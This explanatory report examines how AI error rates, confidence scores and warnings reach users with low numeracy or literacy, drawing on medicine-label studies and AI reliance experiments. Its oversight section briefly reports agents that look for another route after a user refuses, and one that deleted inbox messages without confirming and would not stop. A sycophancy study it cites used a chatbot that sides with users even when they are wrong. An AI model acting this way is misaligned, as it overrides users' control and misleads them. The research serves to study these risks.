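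For a single risk, counts have no clear advantage over percentages. Some studies found that people read or remembered percentages better, others found the opposite, and the two formats seem to worry people equally. So "3%" and "3 in 100" may work about equally well for Amir, provided he knows what the hundred refers to. People, including experts, make mistakes when switching between formats. In one of their tables, Ancker and colleagues illustrate the finding about worry with people "equally concerned about a 1% chance and a 10 in 100 chance", where they presumably meant 10%.

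Icon arrays are grids of small figures, often 100, with some coloured in to show how many people are affected. Mirta Galesic, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer have studied them as an aid for people with low numeracy. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes a study by Garcia-Retamero and Galesic of national samples in the United States and Germany, in which the groups of treated and untreated patients differed in size. For example, if 80 of 800 untreated patients die and 5 of 100 treated patients die, the treatment halves the risk, from 10% to 5%, but someone who compares only 80 with 5 will think it does far more. A grid shows everyone in each group, so the difference in size is hard to overlook.

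A simple picture of the whole group probably helps people understand risk numbers, and the choice of picture matters less. *Beyond Fracture Probability* concludes that adding icon arrays to numbers substantially improves understanding, even at very low numeracy, and that the gain lasts. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* finds little evidence that icon arrays work better than other charts for people with low numeracy. It also cites a survey in which people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, understood bar graphs better. These claims are compatible because the first compares a picture plus numbers with numbers alone, and the second compares two pictures.

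Much of the remaining evidence comes from people who are good with numbers. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, 858 parents and professionals read a grid of 100 figures correctly more often than other formats, but 94% of them also correctly answered a numeracy question about a coin. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* reached the conclusion stated in its title. Letting users choose the display is not a good substitute for testing it, since students in *The Lure of Beauty* chose largely by attractiveness rather than ease of understanding.

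For Noreen, the phone could show a grid of a hundred small bills, three of them red, while a voice says that three of every hundred bills go wrong.

### Right 97% of the time

AI companies often publish benchmark scores, which give the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly. Suppose an assistant scores 97% and Noreen asks it one question a day. If each answer independently has a 97% chance of being right, the chance of a month without a mistake is

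0.97 × 0.97 × … (30 times) = 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40

Someone who asks one question a day of an AI assistant that is 97% accurate has about a 60% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in a month, and should expect about eleven in a year. Most people would not guess this from "97%", which is an excellent mark in school.

The errors may not be independent. If Noreen asks the same question about the same tablet every morning and the assistant always answers it the same way, she has a 97% chance of a perfect month and a 3% chance of thirty wrong answers. The average number of wrong answers is the same as if the errors were independent, but repeated errors are much more dangerous with a medicine because she never gets a correct answer that might make her suspicious.

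The 97% was also measured on the benchmark's questions, which may be quite unlike Noreen's. Suppose four-fifths of those questions are general and the rest are about medicines, and the assistant gets 99% of the general ones and 89% of the medicine ones right. Its overall score is 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 89 = 97%. If Noreen asks mostly about her medicines, its accuracy on her questions is about 89%, and her chance of thirty correct answers in a row falls to about 3%.

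A benchmark also usually consists of neatly typed questions, whereas Noreen may ask hers aloud in a noisy kitchen or photograph a creased letter. Some research suggests that models answer less educated users less accurately. The company may have replaced the model since it measured the score.

Accuracy figures for the same program can differ widely, even when all of them are correct. For an experiment on skin cancer screening, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, trained an image classifier that was 97% accurate on the pictures it had learned from, 83% on a second set and 80% on the fifteen pictures that participants saw. Anyone who heard only the first figure would trust the classifier too much.

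People may misuse an AI's accuracy figure even when it is correct. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which stating any accuracy for an AI made people rely on it more, even 50% on questions with two possible answers, which is no better than chance. People can also rely on an AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% of the questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing its answers, so they probably rejected a lot of good advice. The more confident they were in their own first answer, the less likely they were to take the AI's.

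### Confidence percentages

A confidence score, unlike an average accuracy figure, comes with a single answer, so it is meant to show Noreen which of tonight's answers to doubt. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct. For example, about 85 of every 100 answers marked 85% should be right.

A good signal of which answers are doubtful would save users much of the work of checking. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 3 of them wrong, and marks 10 as doubtful, including 2 of the 3 wrong ones. A user who checks only those 10 catches two-thirds of the errors by checking a tenth of the answers. This works only if the assistant marks most of its wrong answers and the user checks the answers it marks.

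The largest test so far suggests that people respond only slightly to an AI's stated confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong, and the wrong dose was up to five times the correct one. Some participants saw a label reading high or low confidence, some saw 85% or 30%, and others saw sources, a confident or doubtful phrase, or nothing extra. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and of low-confidence answers at 3.62. They also hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63 on average.

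Participants were judging a stranger's conversation, and they might have paid more attention to a question about their own tablets. The researchers also assigned confidence levels regardless of whether the answers were right, so the experiment measured how far people follow a score, not whether an accurate score would help them. After learning that an answer was wrong, people who had seen high confidence lost more trust than those who had seen low confidence. A company therefore has some reason not to overstate its assistant's confidence, if users find out about its mistakes.

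Warren and colleagues had also interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 about what a confidence percentage means. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Most preferred percentages to words because the numbers seemed exact, yet in the large experiment participants trusted percentages the least of all the displays.

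In Cao and colleagues' skin cancer experiment, fifty people judged fifteen photographs, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their minds. Participants saw either no confidence information or the AI's confidence as a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency. Only those shown the frequency were more likely to switch to the AI's verdict when its confidence was higher.

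None of the formats kept people from following bad advice. When the AI was wrong and the participant had started out right, 44% switched to the wrong answer with no confidence information and 50% to 61% switched with it. That difference could be due to chance. The frequency sentence was complicated. In one example, the AI would call 72 of 100 similar pictures benign, and 51 of those would really be benign. A reader with low numeracy could easily compare the 51 with 100 instead of 72 and conclude that the AI is right half the time.

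Other experiments also found that showing an AI's confidence or uncertainty changed how much people relied on it without improving their judgement. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, participants agreed with the AI less and took longer when its confidence was low, while high confidence slightly lowered their performance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more without making them better at finding its errors. Marking it more coarsely, on relations within the answer, led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they felt the AI had done the checking.

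### "I am fairly sure"

Phrases seem to suit a talking assistant. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) argues for hedges such as "probably" or "I am not entirely sure", because they are easy to produce and people already express doubt this way. Noreen has heard people say "I'm fairly sure" all her life and needs no arithmetic to understand it.

She may still hear a different probability from the one the assistant intends. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* asked people in Scotland what "likely" meant in avalanche forecasts. When they answered with a count, 54% of users and 53% of forecasters put it at 50% or less. Among users who answered with a percentage chance, only 18% did. The severity and rarity of the events may lower the estimates, but neither users nor forecasters agreed among themselves on what the word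 meant.

Hedges also tend to change how much people trust everything the assistant says. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier work in which hedging made users accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate. But *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds that people rely too heavily on models that sound surer than they should. A hedge would help Noreen most if the assistant used it rarely and attached it to the doubtful part, for instance by saying that it is sure of the name on the box but could not make out the dose.

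These experiments reveal little about people with low numeracy. Warren and colleagues matched their sample to American adults by education, so it probably included many such people, but they compared displays and topics, not levels of numeracy. Cao and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with statistics, and the more familiar ones were more likely to switch to the AI's view. But participants were 26 years old on average, and 30 of the 50 had a university degree.

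Instead of giving Amir a percentage, the company could have the assistant tell him, "This year I will probably get about one of your bills wrong, and I won't know which." He would know which bills and what period the estimate covers, and he would have nothing to calculate. To use this sentence honestly, the company would have to measure errors on bills like his. Nobody seems to have tested whether people with low numeracy check an assistant's work more sensibly after hearing a sentence like that than after seeing "97% accurate".

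## Warnings, from medicine labels to "AI can make mistakes"

Even if Amir understands that the assistant will get about one of his bills wrong this year, he still has to work out what to do about it. A good warning would tell him. A warning is meant to change what a person does about a hazard, and it works only if the person notices it, understands it, judges that it applies to them and acts on it.

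A disclosure aims only to inform. "Our staff may read your letters" succeeds once Noreen knows it, even if she changes nothing. A disclaimer mainly limits a company's liability, and can do so even if nobody reads it. ChatGPT and Gemini display some form of the notice "AI can make mistakes" on every screen, and it could be a warning, a disclosure or a disclaimer. The economist Joshua Gans, in *What is the optimal level of hallucination*, takes it as a disclaimer, meaning "don't blame us if this isn't reliable", and points out that users get no guidance on how to check. A company that intended it as a warning would want to know whether people check more answers after seeing it.

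### Repeating a dose and counting it out

Medicine labels are the best-studied messages of this kind. For decades, researchers have tested the same few sentences on patients, sometimes asking them to follow an instruction as well as explain it.

In the best-known test, Terry Davis and colleagues interviewed 395 patients in the waiting rooms of three American clinics that mostly served poor people. They showed each patient five labelled pill bottles and asked how they would take each medicine. *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions* (Lin, 2007) reports that raters marked 374 of the 1,975 answers wrong, about 19%. More than half of the errors were about the dose, and 28% were about how often to take the medicine. Only 3% of the errors came from people who admitted they couldn't read. According to California Healthline's *Patient Safety*, 46.3% of the patients misunderstood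 at least one label, as did 37.7% of those with adequate literacy.

Patient Care's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients* quotes results for a label that read "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". Among patients with low literacy, who read at or below a sixth-grade level, 70.7% could state the instruction correctly, but only 34.7% could show how many pills to take in a day. The researchers asked for a count only from patients who had stated the instruction correctly. So if both percentages refer to all the patients with low literacy, about half of those who could state the instruction could not show the right number of pills.

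Michael Wolf, one of the researchers, said the most common mistake was to take two pills a day, and he blamed the awkward wording rather than people's arithmetic. If Noreen photographs a box of tablets and a talking assistant reads the label aloud word for word, she may, like the patients who could repeat the instruction, know the words and still take half the dose.

The interviews may overstate the danger. MDedge's *Literacy affects drug label reading* notes that the researchers didn't observe how patients took their medicines or whether errors occurred, and didn't ask whether patients had taken these drugs before. Someone who has used the same tablets for ten years may correctly take four a day even if she gives an interviewer the wrong number, so the results apply best to new prescriptions.

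Better wording helps a good deal. Researchers later asked 359 patients in Shreveport, Chicago and New York to explain ten dose instructions. Only 53% understood instructions that gave an interval in hours, and 61% understood those that gave a number of times a day. Understanding rose to 77% with clock times and 89% with parts of the day, such as "morning". Parts of the day are less exact than clock times but probably easier to fit around meals and sleep. Patients with low literacy were more likely than others to misunderstand even the clearer wording.

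This research has influenced official advice. In its labelling standard, the U.S. Access Board, a federal agency, tells pharmacists to write "Take 2 tablets in the morning and 2 tablets in the evening" instead of "Take two tablets twice daily". *Explicit and Standardized Prescription Medicine Instructions*, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), offers model instructions based on morning, noon, evening and bedtime, with translations into five languages. An assistant could make the same conversion whenever it reads a label to Noreen, but it would then be interpreting the label and could get it wrong.

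### Eight warning stickers

Pharmacists also put stickers on bottles to warn patients about particular hazards. For *Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels* (2006), Davis, Wolf and colleagues showed eight common stickers to 251 patients at a public hospital in Louisiana and asked what each one meant. An answer counted as correct only if it covered everything on the sticker. The table gives the share of correct answers and shortens the wording of some stickers. The reading grades come from a formula based on sentence length and how common the words are.

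| Sticker | Grade of the text | Patients reading at grade 6 or below | Grades 7 to 8 | Grade 9 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One step* | | | | |
| Take with food | Beginner | 78.4% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Do not chew or crush, swallow whole | 5 | 46.0% | 84.6% | 77.8% |
| Take with plenty of water | 4 | 36.5% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| No alcohol while taking this medicine | 8 | 41.9% | 65.4% | 59.6% |
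| For external use only | 1 or below | 8.1% | 64.1% | 77.8% |
| *Several steps* | | | | |
| Avoid long or strong exposure to sunlight | 12 | 4.1% | 35.9% | 35.4% |
| Refrigerate, shake well, discard after a date | 7 | 8.1% | 18.0% | 22.2% |
| No dairy products, antacids or iron within an hour | 10 | 0.0% | 6.4% | 14.1% |

"For external use only" has nearly the easiest text of the eight labels, yet just six of the 74 weakest readers could explain it. Davis and colleagues suggest that it failed because it doesn't clearly state an action and its wording is unfamiliar. "Take with food," by contrast, names an action in everyday words. Readability formulas can miss these problems in consent forms too, but they are very easy to see on a four-word label.

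Patients in all three groups did badly on stickers with several steps. Long words explain some of this, but probably not all. The text about refrigerating and shaking is slightly easier to read than the text about alcohol, but only 22% of the best readers explained it correctly, compared with 60% for alcohol. The strict scoring also widens the gap, because a patient who left out one step counted as wrong. Missing a step still matters, since a medicine that is shaken well but not refrigerated may spoil.

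Some patients took a warning to mean its opposite. One thought "Do not chew or crush, swallow whole" meant that the pill should be chewed and crushed first. Someone who recognises "chew" and "crush" but misses "not" would make this mistake, which is a reason to name only the right action.

The wording of several stickers is easy to improve. The review *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* describes interviews by Webb and colleagues with 85 adults, 56% of whom had limited health literacy. They recommended "on your skin" instead of "external" and "limit your time in the sun" instead of "prolonged or excessive exposure".

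Pictures help less reliably. Northwestern University's *Researchers Simplify Prescription Bottle Warnings* (2010) reports that new icons improved understanding among patients with low health literacy, after designers had asked patients what each message made them picture. But *The effect of illustrations on patient comprehension of medication instruction labels* (Hwang, Tram and Knarr, 2005) found that all 130 patients in its Toronto study understood three simple labels with or without drawings, so the drawings could not improve understanding. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* calls the results on icons mixed.

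An icon may work best when it only has to identify something. Many cold remedies and painkillers contain the same drug, acetaminophen (also called paracetamol), and people overdose by combining them. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* describes an experiment in which an icon for acetaminophen reduced such errors in invented scenarios, apparently more among people with limited literacy.

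### Cards about the risks of AI

"AI can make mistakes" uses familiar words, but like "For external use only" it doesn't name an action. Zhou, Tu and colleagues tested whether a much fuller warning does better in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026). They showed 500 American adults, recruited online, five scripted conversations in which a chatbot answered questions about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. For 116 people, the only warning was "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the chat window.

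The other 384 participants first read a set of cards. Each card named a risk, explained it briefly, and showed a health conversation that had gone wrong and why. Some sets covered the risks of AI in general, and others covered its risks in health. Some also explained how language models work, for example that they generate text by probability and can't easily trace its sources. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card, then rate its importance and say whether they already knew the information.

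The cards lowered people's trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = −0.45). About two-thirds of people who saw only the short notice trusted AI more than the average person who had read the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how the models work may have lowered it a little further, but that result could be due to chance.

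The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI for health questions. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In written comments, many participants concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few mentioned what they would verify or how, which may explain the result. The examples also misled some people. One participant concluded from a card about privacy that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

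The cards' effects depended on what people already knew. Zhou and colleagues measured AI literacy with two quiz questions, one on what a language model is and one on how to treat the information it gives. Among people who saw only the short notice, those who knew least trusted AI most and were most confident about when to rely on it. The cards reduced trust most among these people, which narrowed the gap in trust. Only people with higher AI literacy became more confident after reading the cards. People who don't much enjoy analytical thinking became less confident.

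Zhou and colleagues see the loss of confidence as a sign that the cards can backfire. It could also be an improvement, since people who know little about AI but feel sure when to rely on it should perhaps feel less sure. The experiment can't settle this because it measured people's confidence, not the quality of their decisions.

Some of these subgroup findings may also be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues report fifteen such tests in one place and ten in another. If there were no real effects, fifteen independent tests would have about a 54% chance of producing at least one apparently significant result. The link between AI literacy and confidence would survive a correction for multiple testing, but the findings on trust by AI literacy and on analytical thinking would not.

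The experiment provides little evidence about people with limited literacy. Participants had to be able to read English, 55% had at least a bachelor's degree, and nobody measured how well they read. The researchers took the text of the cards unchanged from academic lists of risks, and they accept that some of it may be too technical. Noreen couldn't have read the cards at all. Every group was given a notice, so the experiment also can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has an effect of its own.

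### Lower trust and better judgement

A person who trusts an assistant less will reject more of its wrong answers, but usually more of its right ones too. The aim should be appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose Noreen asks 100 questions about her medicines, and the assistant answers 90 correctly. The table shows invented results with no warning, with a general warning that makes her suspicious of every answer, and with a warning that appears mainly on doubtful answers.

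| | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 85 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 86 |
| General warning | 60 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 64 |
| Targeted warning | 83 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 90 |

The general warning keeps her from using three wrong answers, but also 25 right ones. Researchers who surveyed her trust would count the warning as a success.

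The warning might still be worth having if wrong advice is dangerous enough. In this example, accepting a wrong answer would have to be more than eight times as harmful as rejecting a right one, since 25 ÷ 3 is about 8.3. That is quite possible for a question about the dose of a heart medicine. The harm of rejecting a right answer also depends on what she does next. If she rings a pharmacist, she has only made an extra phone call, but if she has nobody to ask, she may go without a tablet she needed.

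Experiments that separate right from wrong advice have found effects similar to that of the general warning in the table. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested several ways of discouraging people from relying too much on a language model. Most reduced reliance on good advice as well as bad. A disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, but only on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants also gained more confidence when they made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the model, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had decided correctly.

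Other results are a little more encouraging. In a university class, disclaimers inside a GPT-4 tutor's replies seemed to reduce students' reliance on it when it gave incorrect advice. The disclaimers may have had some effect because the students were working on an assignment and had a reason to get the answer right.

People can also accept a warning and still follow the advice it was about. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some people saw a banner above the chat throughout. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Another, which warned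 that the chatbot may "validate you even when you are wrong", slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was. But it didn't reliably make them less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to apologise.

The gap between what people thought of the chatbot and how much it influenced them may be narrower than this suggests. The specific banner changed perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, a statistically significant effect. It changed people's sense of being in the right by 0.08, which was not significant, but the margin of error reaches 0.19, so a small benefit remains possible. The estimates for willingness to make up were closer to zero.

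Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may not feel personally relevant, since people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. One participant in Zhou's experiment wrote that they were not greatly concerned about the risks for themselves, but were concerned for others. Noreen might also agree that the assistant makes mistakes and still assume that tonight's answer, which sounded sensible, is fine.

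*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews research on chatbots that speak for an organisation such as a bank or hospital. It distinguishes doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Few studies have measured doubting and checking directly, it finds, so it is hard to tell at which step warnings fail. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes the review's findings on warnings as weak and mixed. It adds that people may give more authority to a chatbot that appears to speak for their bank or hospital than to a general one. If Noreen's bank supplied the assistant, a warning would also have to overcome any added authority.

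### The same notice under every answer

People tend to stop responding to a signal that keeps recurring without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. A permanent notice under a chat window seems almost certain to produce it. Because the same notice appears whether the answer is right or wrong, it doesn't help a regular user choose which answers to check, and she loses little by ignoring it.

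Direct evidence for habituation to AI notices is poor. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people, most of them highly educated, to rate short passages on finance, medicine and AI. The passages had a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end in plain or bold type, or none. Position made no significant difference to how much people felt the disclaimer had influenced them. Todkar reports signs that people had stopped noticing banners, because passages about AI scored 3.11 out of 5 for influence with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. That difference is too small to mean anything. People who saw no disclaimer should not have felt moderately influenced by one, so the question probably measured something else.

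Some survey participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more because of it. This is natural, since we usually think well of people who admit their limits. But the company prints the same disclaimer under every answer, so it doesn't show that the assistant has detected a problem with a particular one.

A proper test of habituation would follow people for months, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they showed their cards only once.

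Meanwhile, disclaimers inside the answers have become rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 health questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

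The baseline comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers tested the models through the developer interface, so people using the apps may have seen something different. The newest models in the study are also well over a year old. Still, the decline is so large that these limitations are unlikely to explain all of it.

Disclaimers were also rarest where an error could do the most immediate harm. Across all the years and models, 12.6% of answers about mental health included a disclaimer, compared with 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about medicines and their interactions. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about medicines.

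Most readers probably haven't lost much as these disclaimers have become rarer. "I am not a doctor" is a disclaimer rather than a warning, since it names no hazard and gives no instruction. Advice to see a doctor is closer to a warning because it names an action. Sharma and colleagues did not count that advice, because it doesn't state the model's limitations, so their figures don't show whether it has become rarer too.

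The change may matter more for people who listen to their assistant. The voice reads out any caution that is part of the answer, but someone whose phone is on the kitchen table may never see a notice at the edge of the screen. If the app doesn't read the notice aloud, Noreen gets no warning.

Sharma and colleagues recommend including a disclaimer in every health answer and adapting it to how serious the case is. These recommendations conflict. If Noreen hears a caution after every question about cough sweets, she will probably have stopped listening by the time she asks about her heart tablets. Adapting the caution to the case is the better recommendation, and it would mean leaving the caution out of most answers.

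### What a useful AI warning would tell Noreen

Suppose Noreen photographs a new box of tablets and asks how many to take, but the print is smudged and the assistant can't read the number. It could give its best guess and leave "AI can make mistakes" on the screen. Or it could tell her, "I can't read how many tablets to take. Ask the pharmacist before you take any. Shall I ring now?"

Unlike "AI can make mistakes", the spoken version names a specific hazard. Noreen knows the problem is the number of tablets, so she needn't doubt what the assistant told her about the name on the box or about taking the tablets with food. She has no reason to think the warning is meant for other people, because it concerns the box in her hand.

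It requires one action, as the best-understood stickers did, and she can do it without reading. An offer to dial the number removes most of the remaining effort. Notices that tell users to check important information require several steps, because she would have to find another source, read it, compare it with the answer and decide which to believe. Most patients in the sticker study couldn't explain the stickers with several steps, even though those stickers spelled the steps out, which the notices don't do.

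The warning also comes at the moment she needs it. If it had appeared on a card when she installed the app, she would have had to remember it for months. A spoken warning is hard to miss, but it takes up time in every conversation where it appears, so the assistant should use it seldom.

A warning like this also tells her what to do when she is worried. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers that found frightening messages work better when they also explain how to respond to the risk. A warning that only alarms her, like the Lahore pictures, may just make her wary of everything.

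Medicine stickers have a large advantage over warnings about AI because a pharmacist knows which drugs react badly with alcohol and can label those bottles. An AI company usually doesn't know which of its answers are wrong, and could correct them if it did. The smudged box is an easy case because the assistant can detect the problem, but a confident misreading would come with no warning.

The company can still attach warnings to situations instead of individual errors. It could measure which kinds of request go wrong most often or do the most damage, such as doses, payments to a new account or letters with a legal deadline, and have the assistant give a specific warning for those. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can reliably estimate how often a given request leads to harm, but that companies can show users where harm is likely to arise. The drawback is false alarms. If 5%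 of the assistant's answers about doses are wrong and it sends her to the pharmacist every time, 19 of every 20 calls will only confirm what it told her. She may soon stop calling, and the unnecessary calls may burden the pharmacist.

The action that a warning recommends also needs thought. If the assistant tells Noreen "Don't take any tablets until you are sure" and she can't reach anybody until Monday, she may miss two days of a medicine that she can't safely stop. The warning should direct her to better advice, so the assistant needs to give her a phone number that somebody answers at the weekend.

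Companies could test such warnings much as Davis and colleagues tested the dose instruction. They would play the warning to people with limited literacy, ask what it meant, and then watch what they did with a box of tablets and a telephone. They would need to watch as well as ask, since many patients repeated "two tablets twice daily" correctly and then counted out the wrong number. The test should also include some correct answers from the assistant, because otherwise a warning that made people reject every answer would get a perfect score.

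## Whether users can catch and stop an assistant's mistakes

When the assistant confidently misreads a box of tablets, no warning appears, and only Noreen is in a position to catch the mistake. Companies give her this job when they tell users to check the assistant's answers.

### What effective oversight requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

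- Causal power: she can make a real difference to what the system does or to its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including that something is going wrong and what would put it right.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention as well as freedom.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, since riskier tasks demand more knowledge and power. They hold that anyone with the power, the knowledge and the self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. People's sense of their own responsibility seems to work similarly. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. AI companies' terms make users responsible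 for what an assistant does for them. But on this account, Noreen isn't to blame for a wrong payment if she could not have known it was wrong or could not have stopped it.

Sterz and colleagues mostly describe overseers at work, such as someone standing beside a factory robot with a stop button. They assume that an overseer has basic knowledge, such as how to operate a computer, which not everyone who uses an assistant at home has. Noreen's intentions are better suited to oversight than those of many professionals, because her own health and money are at stake.

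### A letter, a dose and a bill

Suppose a hospital writes to Noreen that it has moved her appointment from 14 March to 24 March, and the assistant reads the letter aloud but gives the date as the 14th. She can go on either day, is listening carefully and wants to get it right, but she doesn't have the correct date because she relies on the assistant to read the letter.

A good reader who heard the wrong date could correct it within seconds by looking at the text, though many wouldn't bother. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), only about a fifth of the 63 people who had got health information from chatbots had cross-checked it. When the assistant reads to Noreen and something sounds odd, she has to find a neighbour or ring the hospital to check.

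She can still do some of the checking herself. She reads short words and numbers, so if the assistant told her that the new date is in the second line, next to the word "March", she could confirm it. This doesn't work for a line the assistant has skipped, because she wouldn't know to look for it. An app from another company might catch the omission, though two apps built on the same model may well make the same mistake.

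If she asks how many tablets to take, she has complete power over the result, because she takes the tablets herself. Her access to the facts fails again, this time partly because she leaves out information. The right answer may depend on the cold remedy she took at lunch, but she doesn't realise it is relevant and the assistant doesn't ask. Self-control may fail too, since people sometimes ask about medicines at three in the morning, in pain, and Sterz and colleagues count severe lack of sleep among the things that undermine it.

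When the assistant asks to pay a bill, Noreen knows her own finances well, but her oversight could fail if she can't stop the payment or isn't paying attention. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which seem to let a person intervene but make no difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. If Noreen can cancel a payment only by typing into a form, the form is close to a pseudo-option for her, though Helen, the retired solicitor, could use it easily.

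Refusing a request may also achieve less than Noreen expects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper about software workers and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks), points out that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed when a user denies a request. If Noreen refused a bank transfer, an agent might try her saved card. Telling an agent to ask first may not work either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

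In all three settings, a mistake is much easier to catch if something visibly goes wrong. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI agent to help. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a defect that passed all the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but even though they could read the code, they often missed the hidden defects and were often highly confident when they did. Noreen's wrong date likewise stays hidden until she arrives at the hospital on the wrong day.

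### The trial in Nature Medicine

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) is the best test of whether ordinary people can use an assistant's advice. In this randomised trial, 1,298 UK adults were each given one or two of ten written medical scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each had a language model to consult: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

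Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people who used the models, and chose the right action about as often. Participants overall chose the right action 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

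Some of the loss happened before the models gave their advice. In conversation, they mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 95% when working alone. The rest happened afterwards, as participants named a relevant condition about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than chance.

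Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users asked questions that allowed only a narrow answer, such as whether stress might be the cause. One user explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models also made mistakes, and in one conversation the model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

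In one example, two people described symptoms of a bleed on the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of a bleed. That omission may explain much of the difference, which Bean and colleagues present as inconsistency in the model. A doctor would have asked how the headache started, but the user who left it out could not tell from the answer that anything was missing.

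The researchers recorded participants' education and English fluency and tested in the supplement whether these distorted the results, but the article itself has no separate result for people with less schooling. Participants had to read a detailed scenario and type to a chatbot, so probably few of them had much trouble reading or writing. People with limited literacy might do worse, since they may have less practice at picking out the details a stranger needs. Participants also acted out an illness. Someone who is really ill knows where it hurts without reading it, so they might leave out less, but they might also be frightened.

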